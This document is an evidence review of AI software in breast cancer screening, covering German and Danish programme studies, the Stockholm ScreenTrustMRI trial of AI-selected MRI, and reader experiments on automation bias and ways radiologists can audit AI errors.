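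In a smaller German study that used Transpara, the extra cancers that the AI found were also mostly slow-growing. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) followed 15,356 women at one screening unit, where two radiologists and the AI read the mammograms. The two radiologists alone would have found 105 cancers, and the AI added 10. Nine of the 10 were invasive, and all nine resembled luminal A tumours. The software missed 13 cancers that the radiologists caught, four of them triple-negative, an aggressive subtype. Lehnen and colleagues therefore warn against dropping a human reader, though the warning is tentative because the numbers are small.

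The 10 extra cancers came with 149 extra recalls. Vejborg (2026), in *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, estimates that one recall examination takes as much work as 30 to 50 single readings. By that estimate, the extra recalls added as much work as 4,500 to 7,500 readings in a unit that had done about 30,700.

### Denmark before and after

Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, adopted AI in its screening programme mainly to reduce radiologists' workload while keeping quality stable. Ilse Vejborg, who heads the programme, and her team had first simulated several workflows on the mammograms of 114,421 women. If the AI had been the only reader and set to find as many cancers as the radiologists, false alarms would have risen from 2,107 to 5,825. In the workflow that the region introduced on 18 November 2021, one radiologist reads the mammograms that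 receive a low score from the AI system, Transpara, and two read the others with the AI's help. In May 2022 the region raised the cutoff for single reading from a score of 5 to 7.

*Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening* (Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, 2024) compared women screened in the year before the switch to AI with those screened in the year after. The rates of in-situ cancer can be calculated from its counts.

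| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 60,751 | 58,246 |
| Recalled | 3.09% | 2.46% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| In-situ cancers per 1,000 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 22.6% | 33.6% |
| Median time since last screening | 845 days | 993 days |

In Denmark, the number of readings fell by a third. Cancers up to 1 centimetre rose from 37% to 45% of those measured, while the share that had not reached the lymph nodes stayed the same. As in Germany, detections of in-situ cancer rose faster than those of invasive cancer, and they made up about half of the increase in detected cancers.

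The last row of the table complicates the comparison, because women in the AI period had waited five months longer since their previous mammogram. More tumours had had time to become visible, so radiologists without AI would probably have found more cancers too. Vejborg's slides give detection rates by waiting time. Among women who returned after 28 to 32 months, detection rose from 6.4 to 9.6 per 1,000, a clear difference that the longer wait cannot explain.

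However, about three quarters of the women in the AI period had waited longer than that. Their detection rate was 7.7 per 1,000, compared with 6.6 among women who had waited as long before AI. The pre-AI group was so small that the margin of error for its rate runs from 0.8 to 12.5. The women who returned sooner in the AI period may have been unusual, because the programme gave priority to women already treated for breast cancer. Women with that history made up the same small share of those screened in both periods, but in the AI period they may have been concentrated among those who returned early.

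The fall in recalls is also less impressive over a longer period. Between 2018 and 2020 the region recalled 2.5% of women. The rate rose to 3.09% in the year before AI, during the pandemic, and returned to about 2.5% with AI. The AI may have helped, but recalls might have fallen without it. The reduction in readings is much more certain, since it follows from having one reader for two thirds of the women.

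By the end of 2022, Danish radiologists had found 14 cancers in 53,438 mammograms with low AI scores, or one for every 3,800. One radiologist read each of these mammograms, and 215 women were recalled. All 14 cancers were new or had changed since the previous mammogram, which the radiologists had but the AI did not. Vara's software uses earlier mammograms when they are available, so it might have tagged fewer such cancers as normal.

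Nobody knows yet which cancers the single readers missed. EMJ's *AI Enhances Screening Accuracy* reported that two-year follow-up data would be ready in November 2024, but Vejborg's slides from February 2026 still listed interval cancers as the next step, and no results appear to have come out since. In her slides, the national share of interval cancers was almost the same in the 2020–23 screening round as in the one before. These figures cover the whole country and more than a year in which the capital had no AI, so they are weak evidence of its effect. Lauritzen told RSNA that researchers still need to study long-term outcomes and make sure that overdiagnosis does not increase.

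### Why the larger studies count for less

Ciurescu and colleagues pooled the German and Danish results with three other non-randomised studies, covering nearly 700,000 women in total. Radiologists using AI found 22% more cancers, with an uncertainty range of 8 to 37%. The three trials they pooled separately (MASAI, the Stockholm study and a Korean study of single reading) showed a smaller and much less certain gain of 13%, with a range from 17% fewer cancers to 55% more.

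They attribute this to confounding. In before-and-after studies, waiting times and radiologists' experience change along with the software. In PRAIM, the radiologists who chose AI may have differed from those who did not. Hospitals may also be more likely to publish a successful introduction of AI than a disappointing one. Including more women narrows the margin of error but does not correct these biases. Ciurescu and colleagues rate the certainty of the non-randomised evidence as very low and that of MASAI alone as moderate.

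The Danish waiting times and the German weighting are good reasons to accept that argument, but the pooled numbers add little support to it. The trials' margin of error contains that of the other studies, so the two results do not conflict. MASAI's gain of 29% is larger than the 22% from the non-randomised studies, but Stockholm's 4% lowers the trials' average. Ciurescu and colleagues advise against using the pooled figure for the trials. They also list randomised trials that have enrolled women but not yet reported, including one of 150,000 women in Norway and one of 400,000 in the United States.

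## Sending women with normal mammograms for MRI on an AI score

In the trials and programmes so far, an AI flag helped a woman only if a radiologist looking at the same mammogram agreed with it, and panels rejected most of the flags that only the AI had raised. A team at Karolinska University Hospital in Stockholm instead offered a woman magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) if radiologists had judged her mammogram normal but the AI gave it a high score.

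Breast MRI uses magnets, radio waves and an injected contrast agent that collects in most tumours. Dense tissue can hide a tumour on a mammogram but has little effect on MRI. Scanners are expensive and trained staff are scarce, so a screening programme has to choose whom to scan. The ScreenTrustMRI trial used an AI score to choose. It came from the research group behind ScreenTrustCAD, the Stockholm study of AI as a separate reader. Its main results appeared in *The Lancet* on 30 November 2026.

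### Three networks, one score

The score comes from AISmartDensity, software that the researchers built themselves. Salim, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, describe its three neural networks:

- One estimates underlying risk. Its training images came from women without cancer, and it had to separate those diagnosed within the next five years from those who stayed healthy.
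- One estimates masking, meaning how easily the tissue could hide a tumour. It learned from radiologists' judgements of how hard normal mammograms were to read.
- One looks for signs of a cancer already present. The team combined it with Lunit's commercial detection software, the product in ScreenTrustCAD.

The software puts its scores for cancer signs, masking and risk on a common scale, combines them with equal weight and adjusts for age. As with other risk scores, a woman can therefore get a high result without a suspicious spot on her mammogram. For 16 of the 36 cancers that MRI later found, the masking or risk score was higher than the score for cancer signs.

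On old mammograms, the combined score was better than breast density at identifying women who were later diagnosed with cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps select patients for supplemental breast cancer screening*. Up to 29 of every 1,000 women in the top 8% of scores were diagnosed with cancer within three years.

### From 59,354 women to 559 scans

The hospital enrolled women from April 2021 to April 2023. The trial excluded women whom radiologists had recalled, women with breast implants and women already under special surveillance because of family history or a gene mutation.

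| Step | Women |
|---|---|
| Normal mammogram and a complete AI score | 59,354 |
| Score above the cutoff | 4,103 (6.9%) |
| Invited | 3,821 |
| Agreed to take part | 1,315 |
| Randomly assigned to MRI | 663 |
| Had the scan | 559 |
| Flagged on MRI for further tests | 95 |
| Had a biopsy | 71 |
| Had cancer | 36 |

Gudmundsson (2026) gives slightly higher final counts in *AI pekar ut högriskgrupp för cancer efter normalt mammografisvar*, with 4,555 high scores among 59,810 women, or 7.6%. Either way, the software scored more than 100 women for each one who had an MRI.

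Radiologists could not overrule the AI at the selection stage, but women could choose not to take part, and two thirds of those invited did not join. Some may have been put off because only half the volunteers would get an MRI, so more might accept a routine offer. Of the 663 women assigned to MRI, 90 did not turn up and 14 could not have the scan for medical reasons. The trial had aimed for 2,500 women, according to MedPath's *Image Analysis With Artificial Intelligence to Increase Precision in Breast Cancer Screening*, a copy of its registration, and ended with about half that number.

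MRI flagged 59 women in whom doctors found no cancer. Of these, 35 had a biopsy that showed a harmless finding, about one needless biopsy for every cancer found. The other 24 had no biopsy because doctors, mostly using ultrasound, could not find the spot again. The hospital scheduled repeat scans for them, and one or two may turn out to have cancer.

The radiologists had called 54 of the flagged scans "probably benign", but seven of those women (13%) had cancer. On a mammogram, this label should mean a risk below 2%. Swedish doctors usually try to biopsy such findings at once. In a country where doctors instead wait six months and scan again, those seven women would have been diagnosed later.

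### What counts as a failure

The trial's main outcome combines three events under the name "early detection failure". The researchers followed each woman for 27 months, which covers the two years between Swedish screenings and the next routine mammogram. A woman counted as a failure if she had any of these:

- an interval cancer, of any size;
- an invasive tumour larger than 15 millimetres;
- a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes.

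The last two also include cancers that the next routine mammogram found late. A small tumour that had not spread by that screening does not count, because mammography found it early enough.

*Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports 26.1 failures per 1,000 women in the group without MRI and 4.8 per 1,000 in the MRI group. The flow chart attached to *Forskningsrapport* (Strand, 2026), a report to a Swedish breast cancer charity, shows 652 women in the first group and 663 in the second. The rates therefore represent 17 women without MRI and about three with it.

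Although there were few events, chance alone would produce a gap this large in fewer than one trial in 200. The size of the effect is much less certain. The ratio calculated from these counts is 0.17, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.59, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 40% to 95%. One woman avoided a failure for every 47 assigned to MRI, but the data are consistent with anything from about 29 to 120.

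Interval cancers fell by 19.4 per 1,000 women, or about 13 women, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. The group without MRI must have had between 19.4 and 26.1 interval cancers per 1,000, since the fall cannot exceed the starting rate and interval cancers cannot outnumber failures. The rate in MASAI's double reading group was 1.76 per 1,000, so the AI had clearly picked out women with far more hidden cancer than average.

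Fredrik Strand, the senior researcher, said the team had not expected so dramatic an effect. Part of the surprise was the high rate of interval cancers in the group without MRI. Before the trial, the Stockholm researchers had simulated offering MRI to the women with the highest scores from commercial software. Ridley reported in *AI software can cut screening mammography workload* that this could have caught up to 27% of later interval cancers. Sweden has about 2 interval cancers per 1,000 women. If the selected 7% of women accounted for 27% of these cancers, their rate would be about 8 per 1,000, less than half the rate in the trial's group without MRI.

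AISmartDensity may be better than the earlier software. But Salim and colleagues also accept that women who volunteer may have a higher risk than those who decline. Women in the comparison group presumably knew that a computer had rated them high-risk and that they would not get an MRI, so some may have gone for tests on their own. Any cancer those tests found between screenings, however small, would count as a failure. Both effects would make MRI look more useful than it would be for all women with high scores.

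The way the outcome counts tumours also seems to favour MRI. Of the cancers that MRI found, three had spread to the lymph nodes and about nine measured 17 millimetres or more, though a few of these may have been in situ. The whole MRI group had only about three failures, so the outcome must leave out most of these cancers. A 2-centimetre tumour thus counts as a failure if the next mammogram finds it, but not if MRI found it first. This can be defended because MRI may have found it up to two years sooner. But the outcome mainly measures how often MRI found the cancer first, and is a weaker measure of whether women in the MRI group had less advanced disease overall. A stricter test would compare all tumours above a given size in both groups, including those found by MRI.

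### Choosing by density instead

The Dutch DENSE trial, published in 2019, had already shown that MRI after a normal mammogram can reduce interval cancers. It invited a random selection of women aged 50 to 75 with extremely dense breasts to have an MRI. In Stockholm, 9% of the women with a score had breasts that dense.

| | ScreenTrustMRI | DENSE |
|---|---|---|
| How the trial chose women | High AI score | Extremely dense breasts |
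| Cancers found per 1,000 scans | 64.4 | 16.5 |
| Scans for each cancer found | 16 | 61 |
| Share of women flagged on MRI who had cancer | 38% | 17% |
| Fall in interval cancers per 1,000 women | 19.4 | 4.1 |

In DENSE, interval cancers fell by half among all the women invited and by more than 80% among those who had the scan. The table's figure, a fall of 4.1 per 1,000, must describe the women who had the scan, because a fall of more than 80% would then imply a starting rate of about 5 per 1,000. From that rate, the fall among all the women invited would be about 2.5 per 1,000. The 4.1 figure is the fairer comparison with ScreenTrustMRI, which assigned women to MRI only after they had agreed to take part.

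The AI score and breast density select mostly different women for MRI. Of the 5,515 women in Stockholm with extremely dense breasts, the AI selected 682, or 12%. Five in six of the women it selected had less dense breasts and would not have qualified for the DENSE trial. Salim and colleagues acknowledge that selecting by density could catch some cancers that the AI score would miss.

This comparison is imperfect because the two trials differed in country, women's ages and radiologists, and no trial has randomly assigned women to one method of selection or the other. But those differences would have to be very large to explain a fourfold gap in cancers per scan.

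### Are the extra cancers dangerous ones?

MRI found 36 cancers, but the MRI group had about 14 fewer failures. The other 22 or so would have turned up while still small at the next mammogram, appeared after the 27 months, or never caused symptoms.

Salim and colleagues argue that MRI found the cancers at the right time, because most were invasive and several had more than one tumour site. Thirty of the 35 that surgeons removed were at least partly invasive. Only three were grade I, compared with 37% of invasive cancers in MASAI's AI group. MRI also avoided about one interval cancer for every three cancers it found, compared with one for every seven extra detections in MASAI.

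Other figures are less reassuring. Only five of the removed cancers were grade III, and 33 of the 36 were sensitive to hormones, which usually means a better outlook. MRI found 64 cancers per 1,000 women in a single examination, whereas in the older data only about 29 per 1,000 women with such scores were diagnosed within three years. Counting the three failures, the MRI group had at least 39 cancers. To match that within the 27 months, the other group would have needed about 21 small cancers to be found at the next mammogram, in addition to its 17 failures. That is 32 per 1,000, about six times the usual Swedish detection rate. Some of the excess may have arisen because women at higher risk volunteered. Much of the rest is probably tumours that MRI found more than one screening round early and tumours that would never have mattered, in unknown proportions.

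AuntMinnie's *Screening breast MRI may be considered for high-risk women* (2026) describes a study that points to the same problem in other high-risk women. In that study, MRI found more early-stage cancers than mammography but did not lower the rate of advanced cancer. Overdiagnosis could explain this result, but the study may also have been too small or too short to detect a fall. Karolinska's researchers say longer follow-up is needed to show whether their method reduces deaths.

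Each woman in the trial had only one scan, so the detection rate also includes the backlog of existing cancers that any more sensitive test is expected to find in its first round (the prevalence effect).

### Scanners and money

Offering MRI to the 7% with the highest AI scores among 100,000 women with normal mammograms would require up to 7,000 scans. At the trial's 12 minutes each, that is 1,400 hours of scanning, plus preparation, reading and nearly 900 biopsies. Since 2022, the European Society of Breast Imaging has recommended MRI at least every four years for women aged 50 to 70 with extremely dense breasts, but by 2024 no national programme had adopted the recommendation.

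Salim and colleagues answer the objection about cost by comparing the cost of finding each cancer, assuming that an MRI costs ten times as much as a mammogram. At 64 cancers per 1,000 AI-selected MRI scans, each cancer found costs as much as 155 mammograms. The equivalent figure is 200 for ordinary screening, which finds 5 cancers per 1,000 women, and about 600 for MRI offered on the basis of breast density. The calculation leaves out the cost of further tests and counts overdiagnosed cancers as successes. A full cost-effectiveness study has yet to be done.

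Some follow-up tests are cheaper than MRI. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes the Japanese J-START trial, in which adding ultrasound to mammography for women in their forties raised sensitivity from 77% to 91% and cut interval cancers by about half. Strand suggests contrast-enhanced mammography as another option. The Stockholm team also plans to ask radiologists to re-read the mammograms of women with high scores, since some showed faint signs in hindsight. That would use less MRI capacity, but it would bring back human review, the step at which panels elsewhere dismissed most AI flags.

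The software is not ready for routine use. It has no regulatory approval, its training images came only from Hologic machines, and one hospital ran the trial. Two of the paper's authors also co-founded a company that develops AI for breast imaging, according to a Russian news report on the trial, *Искусственный интеллект подсказал, кому после маммографии нужна МРТ груди* (Хусаинов, 2026).

### Women below the cutoff

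No woman with a low score had an MRI in the trial, so the trial did not measure the benefit of scanning them. However, their failure rate limits the possible benefit. Gudmundsson puts that rate at just under 3 per 1,000, so even if MRI prevented every failure, it would take more than 330 scans to prevent one, compared with 47 among the women the AI selected.

Giving MRI to a group of women with low AI scores would have shown how many cancers it finds in women who have little to gain from it. There may be many, because in a study of women at average risk, cited by Salim and colleagues, MRI found 22.6 extra cancers per 1,000 examinations, whereas a Swedish programme expects only about 7 per 1,000 women to have an interval cancer or a cancer at the next screening.

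There are also far more women below the cutoff. If their rate of late diagnosis applies to all 55,255, about 160 were diagnosed late. Without MRI, about 120 of the 4,555 women with high scores would have been diagnosed late, if they all had the same risk as the volunteers. Even if every selected woman accepted a scan, more than half of the late diagnoses would still occur among women whose AI scores were below the cutoff.

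## What radiologists do when the AI is wrong

In the Stockholm MRI trial, radiologists could not overrule the AI's choice of which women to offer MRI. In nearly every other arrangement they can overrule it, so the outcome depends on how they respond to the AI, including when it is wrong. They may accept a false mark, pass a cancer as normal because the AI did not mark it, or dismiss a correct mark.

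Routine screening records don't show whether a radiologist made a mistake because of the AI or would have made it anyway. Researchers can test this by giving radiologists old mammograms with known outcomes, including some that the AI gets wrong. These test sets contain far more cancers and AI errors than a clinic would see, so the error rates don't carry over directly to practice.

### A pretended AI in Cologne

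In 2023, a team led from University Hospital Cologne published *Automation Bias in Mammography*. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with help from a supposed AI system, but the researchers had set every suggestion themselves.

The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Categories 1 and 2 mean that nothing looks suspicious, and the woman returns to routine screening. Category 3 means "probably benign" and usually leads to another mammogram after about six months. Categories 4 (suspicious) and 5 (highly suspicious) lead to a biopsy.

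The supposed AI suggested the correct category for all of the first ten mammograms, which served as training, and a wrong one for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

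The very experienced radiologists had worked for more than 15 years on average, but wrong suggestions still misled them more than half the time. Experience helped most when the suggested category was too high. On the researchers' score for following suggestions that were too high, inexperienced readers averaged 4.0 and very experienced readers 1.2. A false mark is therefore more likely to lead a beginner than a very experienced radiologist to recall a healthy woman.

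Accepting every AI suggestion would have produced the right category for 28 of the 40 mammograms, or 70%. At the rates in the table, the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% right and the very experienced ones about 71%. The inexperienced radiologists would have done better by copying the AI, because they did not follow a fifth of its correct suggestions.

These results do not show how often wrong AI advice misleads radiologists in practice. The suggestions were wrong 30% of the time. By contrast, fewer than 0.3% of mammograms without a flag would be from women with cancer at the pooled accuracy that Ciurescu and colleagues estimated for deep-learning systems. The ten correct suggestions at the start encouraged trust, and no woman's care depended on the answers. A wrong rating does not always lead to a wrong decision, since women in categories 4 and 5 both have a biopsy. Because the readers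 had a suggestion for every mammogram, the gap between 80% and 20% combines the help from correct advice with the harm from wrong advice.

A more useful measure is how often wrong advice overturns a correct judgment, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (Aubreville, 2026) reports for pathology. Twenty-eight experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, once alone and once with AI. The rate at which wrong advice overturned a correct judgment was 7%. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it appeared to make the resulting errors worse. The task is very different from screening, so the 7% is no better as an estimate for mammography, but it shows how much the size of the effect depends on what researchers count.

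### Explanations and warnings made no difference

Some of the same researchers tested two proposed remedies on a larger group. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) recruited 92 radiologists, about two thirds from Iran and the rest from Europe. Each rated both breasts of 15 women with suggestions from a pretend AI, which were wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. The radiologists gave the correct rating 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong.

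The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to seven groups. One group saw only the AI's suggestion, a second also saw a heatmap of suspicious areas, and a third saw the suggestion, the heatmap and a bar chart of features such as the shape and margin of a mass. The other four groups saw all of this. Three of them first watched a video about medical AI, which covered its strengths, its failings or both, and the fourth watched no video. Neither the explanations nor the videos significantly changed the number of errors.

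One reason may be that radiologists hardly used the fuller explanation. They opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases that had one, but looked at the bar chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. A heatmap shows where the suspicious area is supposed to be but gives no reason for the suspicion. The breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that a heatmap can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

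With about 13 radiologists in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit. More than half of the participants read fewer than ten mammograms a week, so they were not screening specialists. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, by contrast, explanations helped four radiologists classify suspicious lesions as benign or malignant. But they worked from cropped images, so they did not have to search a whole mammogram for something the software had missed.

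### Cancers without a mark

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later the readers read the same mammograms with marks from Lunit's software. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the software missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it falsely marked.

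Of the 14 cancers the software missed, the median reader caught 71% without it and 39% with it, a difference of four or five cancers. The readers' long experience did not prevent this, although in the Cologne study experience had helped readers resist suggestions that were too high.

The false marks did no such damage. Readers correctly cleared 21% of the falsely marked women when working alone and 39% with the software. Hall (2026) concludes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that radiologists handle false marks well. That is generous, because readers using the software still wrongly recalled about six in ten of these women. But most readers would have recalled them anyway, and the software seems to have reassured some readers. It marked any area that scored at least 10 out of 100 and displayed the score. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance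 on mammography* shows one healthy woman whom six of the ten readers recalled when working alone, but only two recalled after seeing that the software's marks scored 10 to 35.

Eye tracking suggests that readers searched a little less when the software had missed a cancer, fixating on 0.44 points per second compared with 0.47 without the software. This 6% drop seems too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers probably looked at the tumour but took the missing mark as a sign that it was harmless, as Alberdi and colleagues had suspected of readers using older prompting software.

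The same influence can help when the marks are right. In 2025 Hall reported on an experiment in which 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms with and without Transpara. With the software they looked longer at areas containing lesions, and their overall accuracy rose by 4%.

### Readers drift towards the software's settings

The Stockholm experiment *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* shows how the absence of AI marks can both help and harm. Three breast radiologists read 758 old mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, using the usual Swedish procedure of two readings and a consensus discussion. Six weeks later they read them again with scores and marks from Lunit's software. The researchers had set the software's threshold to match an average radiologist in routine screening.

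| Before consensus | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 64% | 96% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 84% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 78% | 85% |
| AI alone | 69% | 96% |

The study radiologists did not know what share of the women in the set had cancer. They flagged far more women than the original radiologists had, probably because they noticed how many of the mammograms looked suspicious. The AI's output then moved their decisions part of the way back towards its own settings. After consensus, they recalled 71 fewer healthy women and found 23 fewer cancers with the AI than without it. They missed 39 cancers that they had found without the AI and found 16 that they had missed without it.

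When the two readers changed their minds, they dropped a suspicion 168 times and added one six times. In 57 of the 168 cases, the woman had cancer. Most of these changes concerned findings that a reader had called probably benign. Readers dropped distortions and asymmetries more readily than specks of calcium, and about four in five of the women whose distortions or asymmetries they dropped did not have cancer. They dropped a suspicion based on calcium specks only 17 times, but 12 of those women had cancer.

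Whether such a pull does harm depends on how well the reader would have done alone. The original radiologists, reading in routine conditions, flagged 64% of these cancers, and the software flagged 69%. A pull towards the software would have raised their sensitivity, as probably happened in MASAI. The experiment had no group that read the mammograms twice without AI, so some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

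### Second readers who doubted the machine

Radiologists in Strasbourg made the opposite error, dismissing correct marks. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) asked four radiologists to act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Each second reader saw boxes drawn by a first reader and could keep them, remove them or add new ones. Random assignment determined whether the boxes came from one of five radiologists or from software made by Hera-MI, which employed one of the researchers, and whether the second reader was told the source.

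Pairs with a human first reader had a higher final accuracy (85.0%) than pairs in which the AI read first (80.8%). The AI found about as many cancers as the human first readers but drew more boxes around areas without cancer, and the second readers did not remove enough of them.

Second readers were more critical of the AI than of their colleagues. Among first opinions that were equally right or wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the opinion came from the AI, mainly because second readers removed its false boxes. They also corrected errors more often when they knew who had read first, in 19.1% of readings, compared with 13.6% when they did not know. They rejected 63% of the AI's false boxes on large, harmless calcifications but only 21% of those on benign masses.

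This scepticism led second readers to reject 13 correct boxes, all of them from the AI. Most were on small masses or faint asymmetries, with a median size of 11 millimetres. In six cases the reader did not know that the box came from a machine, so prejudice against AI cannot be the whole explanation. Seeing the software's false boxes may have led readers to expect errors, and some of the rejected boxes were on images that also had a false one.

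Strasbourg readers overruled 13 of the AI's correct marks, or about one in 12. In the London arbitration experiment with Google's software, readers overruled roughly three in four of the early flags on women who had cancer. Much of the difference probably comes from how common cancer was in each study. Nearly two in five of the Strasbourg women had cancer, so readers there had good reason to take any mark seriously.

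In the Strasbourg data, second readers removed 193 of 394 false findings but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader, human or AI, had left unmarked. The missed cancers were probably harder to detect than average, and nobody measured how many the second readers would have found alone. But the extra scrutiny that readers gave to the AI's opinions went mainly to the areas it had marked.

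### The error that leaves no record

| Error | What happens to the woman | When the error can come to light | What a service has on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a false mark | She has further tests, which find no cancer | Within weeks | A recall without cancer |
| Dismissing a correct mark | She goes home | When the cancer surfaces or the next screening finds it | The mark and the decision to dismiss it |
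| Trusting a missing mark | She goes home | When the cancer surfaces or the next screening finds it | A normal reading, like thousands of others |

A screening service that stores the software's marks can later check whether the women whose marks its readers dismissed were diagnosed with cancer, such as the women whose alerts were rejected in Germany. It has no similar record of the cancers that readers missed because the software left them unmarked. Even if a reviewer finds the tumour on the old image after the diagnosis, they cannot tell whether the reader would have noticed it without AI.

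Because breast cancer is rare in screening, over-reliance on AI is a much worse problem. A radiologist who stopped looking at unflagged mammograms would still be correct about 99.7% of the time and would see no immediate sign that anything had changed.

The British readers' detection of cancers that the software had not marked fell from 71% to 39%. To establish a fall of that size by the usual statistical standards, a screening service would need about 37 such cancers read with the software and 37 read without it. With the pooled accuracy from Ciurescu and colleagues, about 2.4 in every 1,000 women have a cancer that the software leaves unmarked, so the service would need about 15,000 women in each group, plus two or three years of follow-up to learn who had cancer. A service that reads every mammogram with AI has no second group to compare with. In the German study, radiologists found fewer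 cancers among mammograms with a visible "normal" tag, but data on more than 460,000 women were not enough to show whether the tag was the cause.

### Forming an opinion first

If radiologists commit to an opinion before they see the AI's result, the absence of an AI mark cannot make them search less carefully. Pesapane calls this the cheapest available protection. The live studies in Stockholm, Hungary and Aberdeen used this order, as did the German alerts.

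There is little direct evidence for requiring radiologists to record an opinion before seeing the AI's suggestion. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite experiments with the older prompting software in which marks visible from the start did more harm than marks that appeared later. In their own experiment, radiologists had to press a button to see the suggestion. They pressed it in 84% of cases, usually in the second half of the time they spent on a mammogram, and wrong suggestions still misled them. They did not have to record an opinion first, and being free to look before consulting the AI was evidently not enough to protect them.

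MASAI, the randomised trial with the best detection result, deliberately broke the rule that radiologists should read the mammogram before seeing the AI score. Neither MASAI nor the live studies directly compared showing the score before and after the radiologist's own reading. Gommers, who led the eye-tracking experiment with Transpara, is running further reader studies on when to show the AI's information, according to RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms*.

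Reading the mammogram before seeing the AI's marks does not stop radiologists from dismissing correct marks, and may encourage it, because they have already decided that the woman is healthy. It does make errors easier to study. Pesapane advises radiologists to write a one-line note every time they overrule the AI or change their reading to match it. If they have saved their first opinion, these notes will also show which suspicions they dropped because the AI had marked nothing.

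### Showing how reliable a result is

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) lists three safeguards that Dratsch suggested after the Cologne experiment: showing users the system's confidence, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their own decisions.

A new attempt to display the software's confidence was presented at the RSNA conference, which ended on 3 December 2026. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, describes software that sorts its results into three zones: reliably suspicious, reliably normal, and a third in which radiologists are advised to rely on their own judgement. When the software marks nothing, radiologists could then see whether that result is reliable.

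Radiologists using the framework found 95% of cancers, compared with 73.3% with ordinary AI and 61.7% alone. Hall's summary line gives 93% instead of 95%. Of the women radiologists called normal when using the framework, 94.6% were free of cancer, compared with 71.1% with ordinary AI and 66.4% alone. Specificity did not differ significantly.

These are large gains, but a third of the women whom the unaided radiologists passed had cancer, so the test set was very different from a screening population. Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the three conditions, so it is hard to tell how much better the radiologists became at separating cancers from healthy cases. Manisha Bahl, a member of the team, said larger reader studies and tests on varied screening populations are needed. Those tests should look closely at the zone for reliable normal results, because a radiologist would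 be told explicitly that a case there was safe to pass, even if it was a cancer.

A simpler change is for the AI to outline the suspicious area. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, 2023) gave radiologists sham AI results for chest X-rays. When the result was falsely "normal", radiologists missed 33% of the lung cancers, compared with 2.7% without AI. When the AI also drew boxes on the images it called abnormal, they missed 20.7% of the same cancers, although these had no box. The researchers suggest that the boxes saved radiologists effort on the marked images, so they could put more into the unmarked ones. But the figures come from four cancers and five radiologists, who always used the version with boxes last, after reading the images three times.

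### Training, and testing with known cases

The evidence that training protects radiologists from wrong AI advice is weak. Sánchez cites a trial outside mammography in which a model's wrong advice misled physicians even though they had been trained in AI literacy. The warning video in the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues had no measurable effect.

Skill at the task gives readers some protection against false marks. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, an experiment with brain scans, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 falsely marked scans unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so 19 times out of 30 with or without AI. The British readers were also experienced, and they resisted false marks but missed more of the cancers that the AI hadn't marked. Training readers to recognise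 false marks therefore won't necessarily help them find cancers the AI misses.

Cancers that the AI misses are rare, but a service can still study how radiologists respond to them by testing with known cases. Taib and colleagues found a drop using ten readers, 14 unmarked cancers and two sessions, whereas routine records would have to cover about 30,000 women to show it. A service could run such a test every year, using cancers that its own software had missed. With only 14 cases, the test would measure a group's performance better than an individual's. Readers also behave differently when they know they are being tested or notice many cancers, as the Stockholm experiment showed. Mixing the old cases into the ordinary worklist would reduce this effect, if the service could keep them out of real women's records.

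Hall quotes an editorial on the British experiment in which the Viennese radiologist Paola Clauser recommended that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of mammograms representative of the women it screens. Her reason was that radiologists used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the X-ray machine.

Shafie, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *TRUST*, describe a way to set an upper limit on the cancer rate among mammograms that an AI system dismisses. If a service checks dismissed mammograms and finds no cancer, the upper limit at 99% confidence is about 4.6 divided by the number checked. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 4,600 mammograms with no cancers, or about 6,600 with one. Each service can repeat the calculation on its own images.

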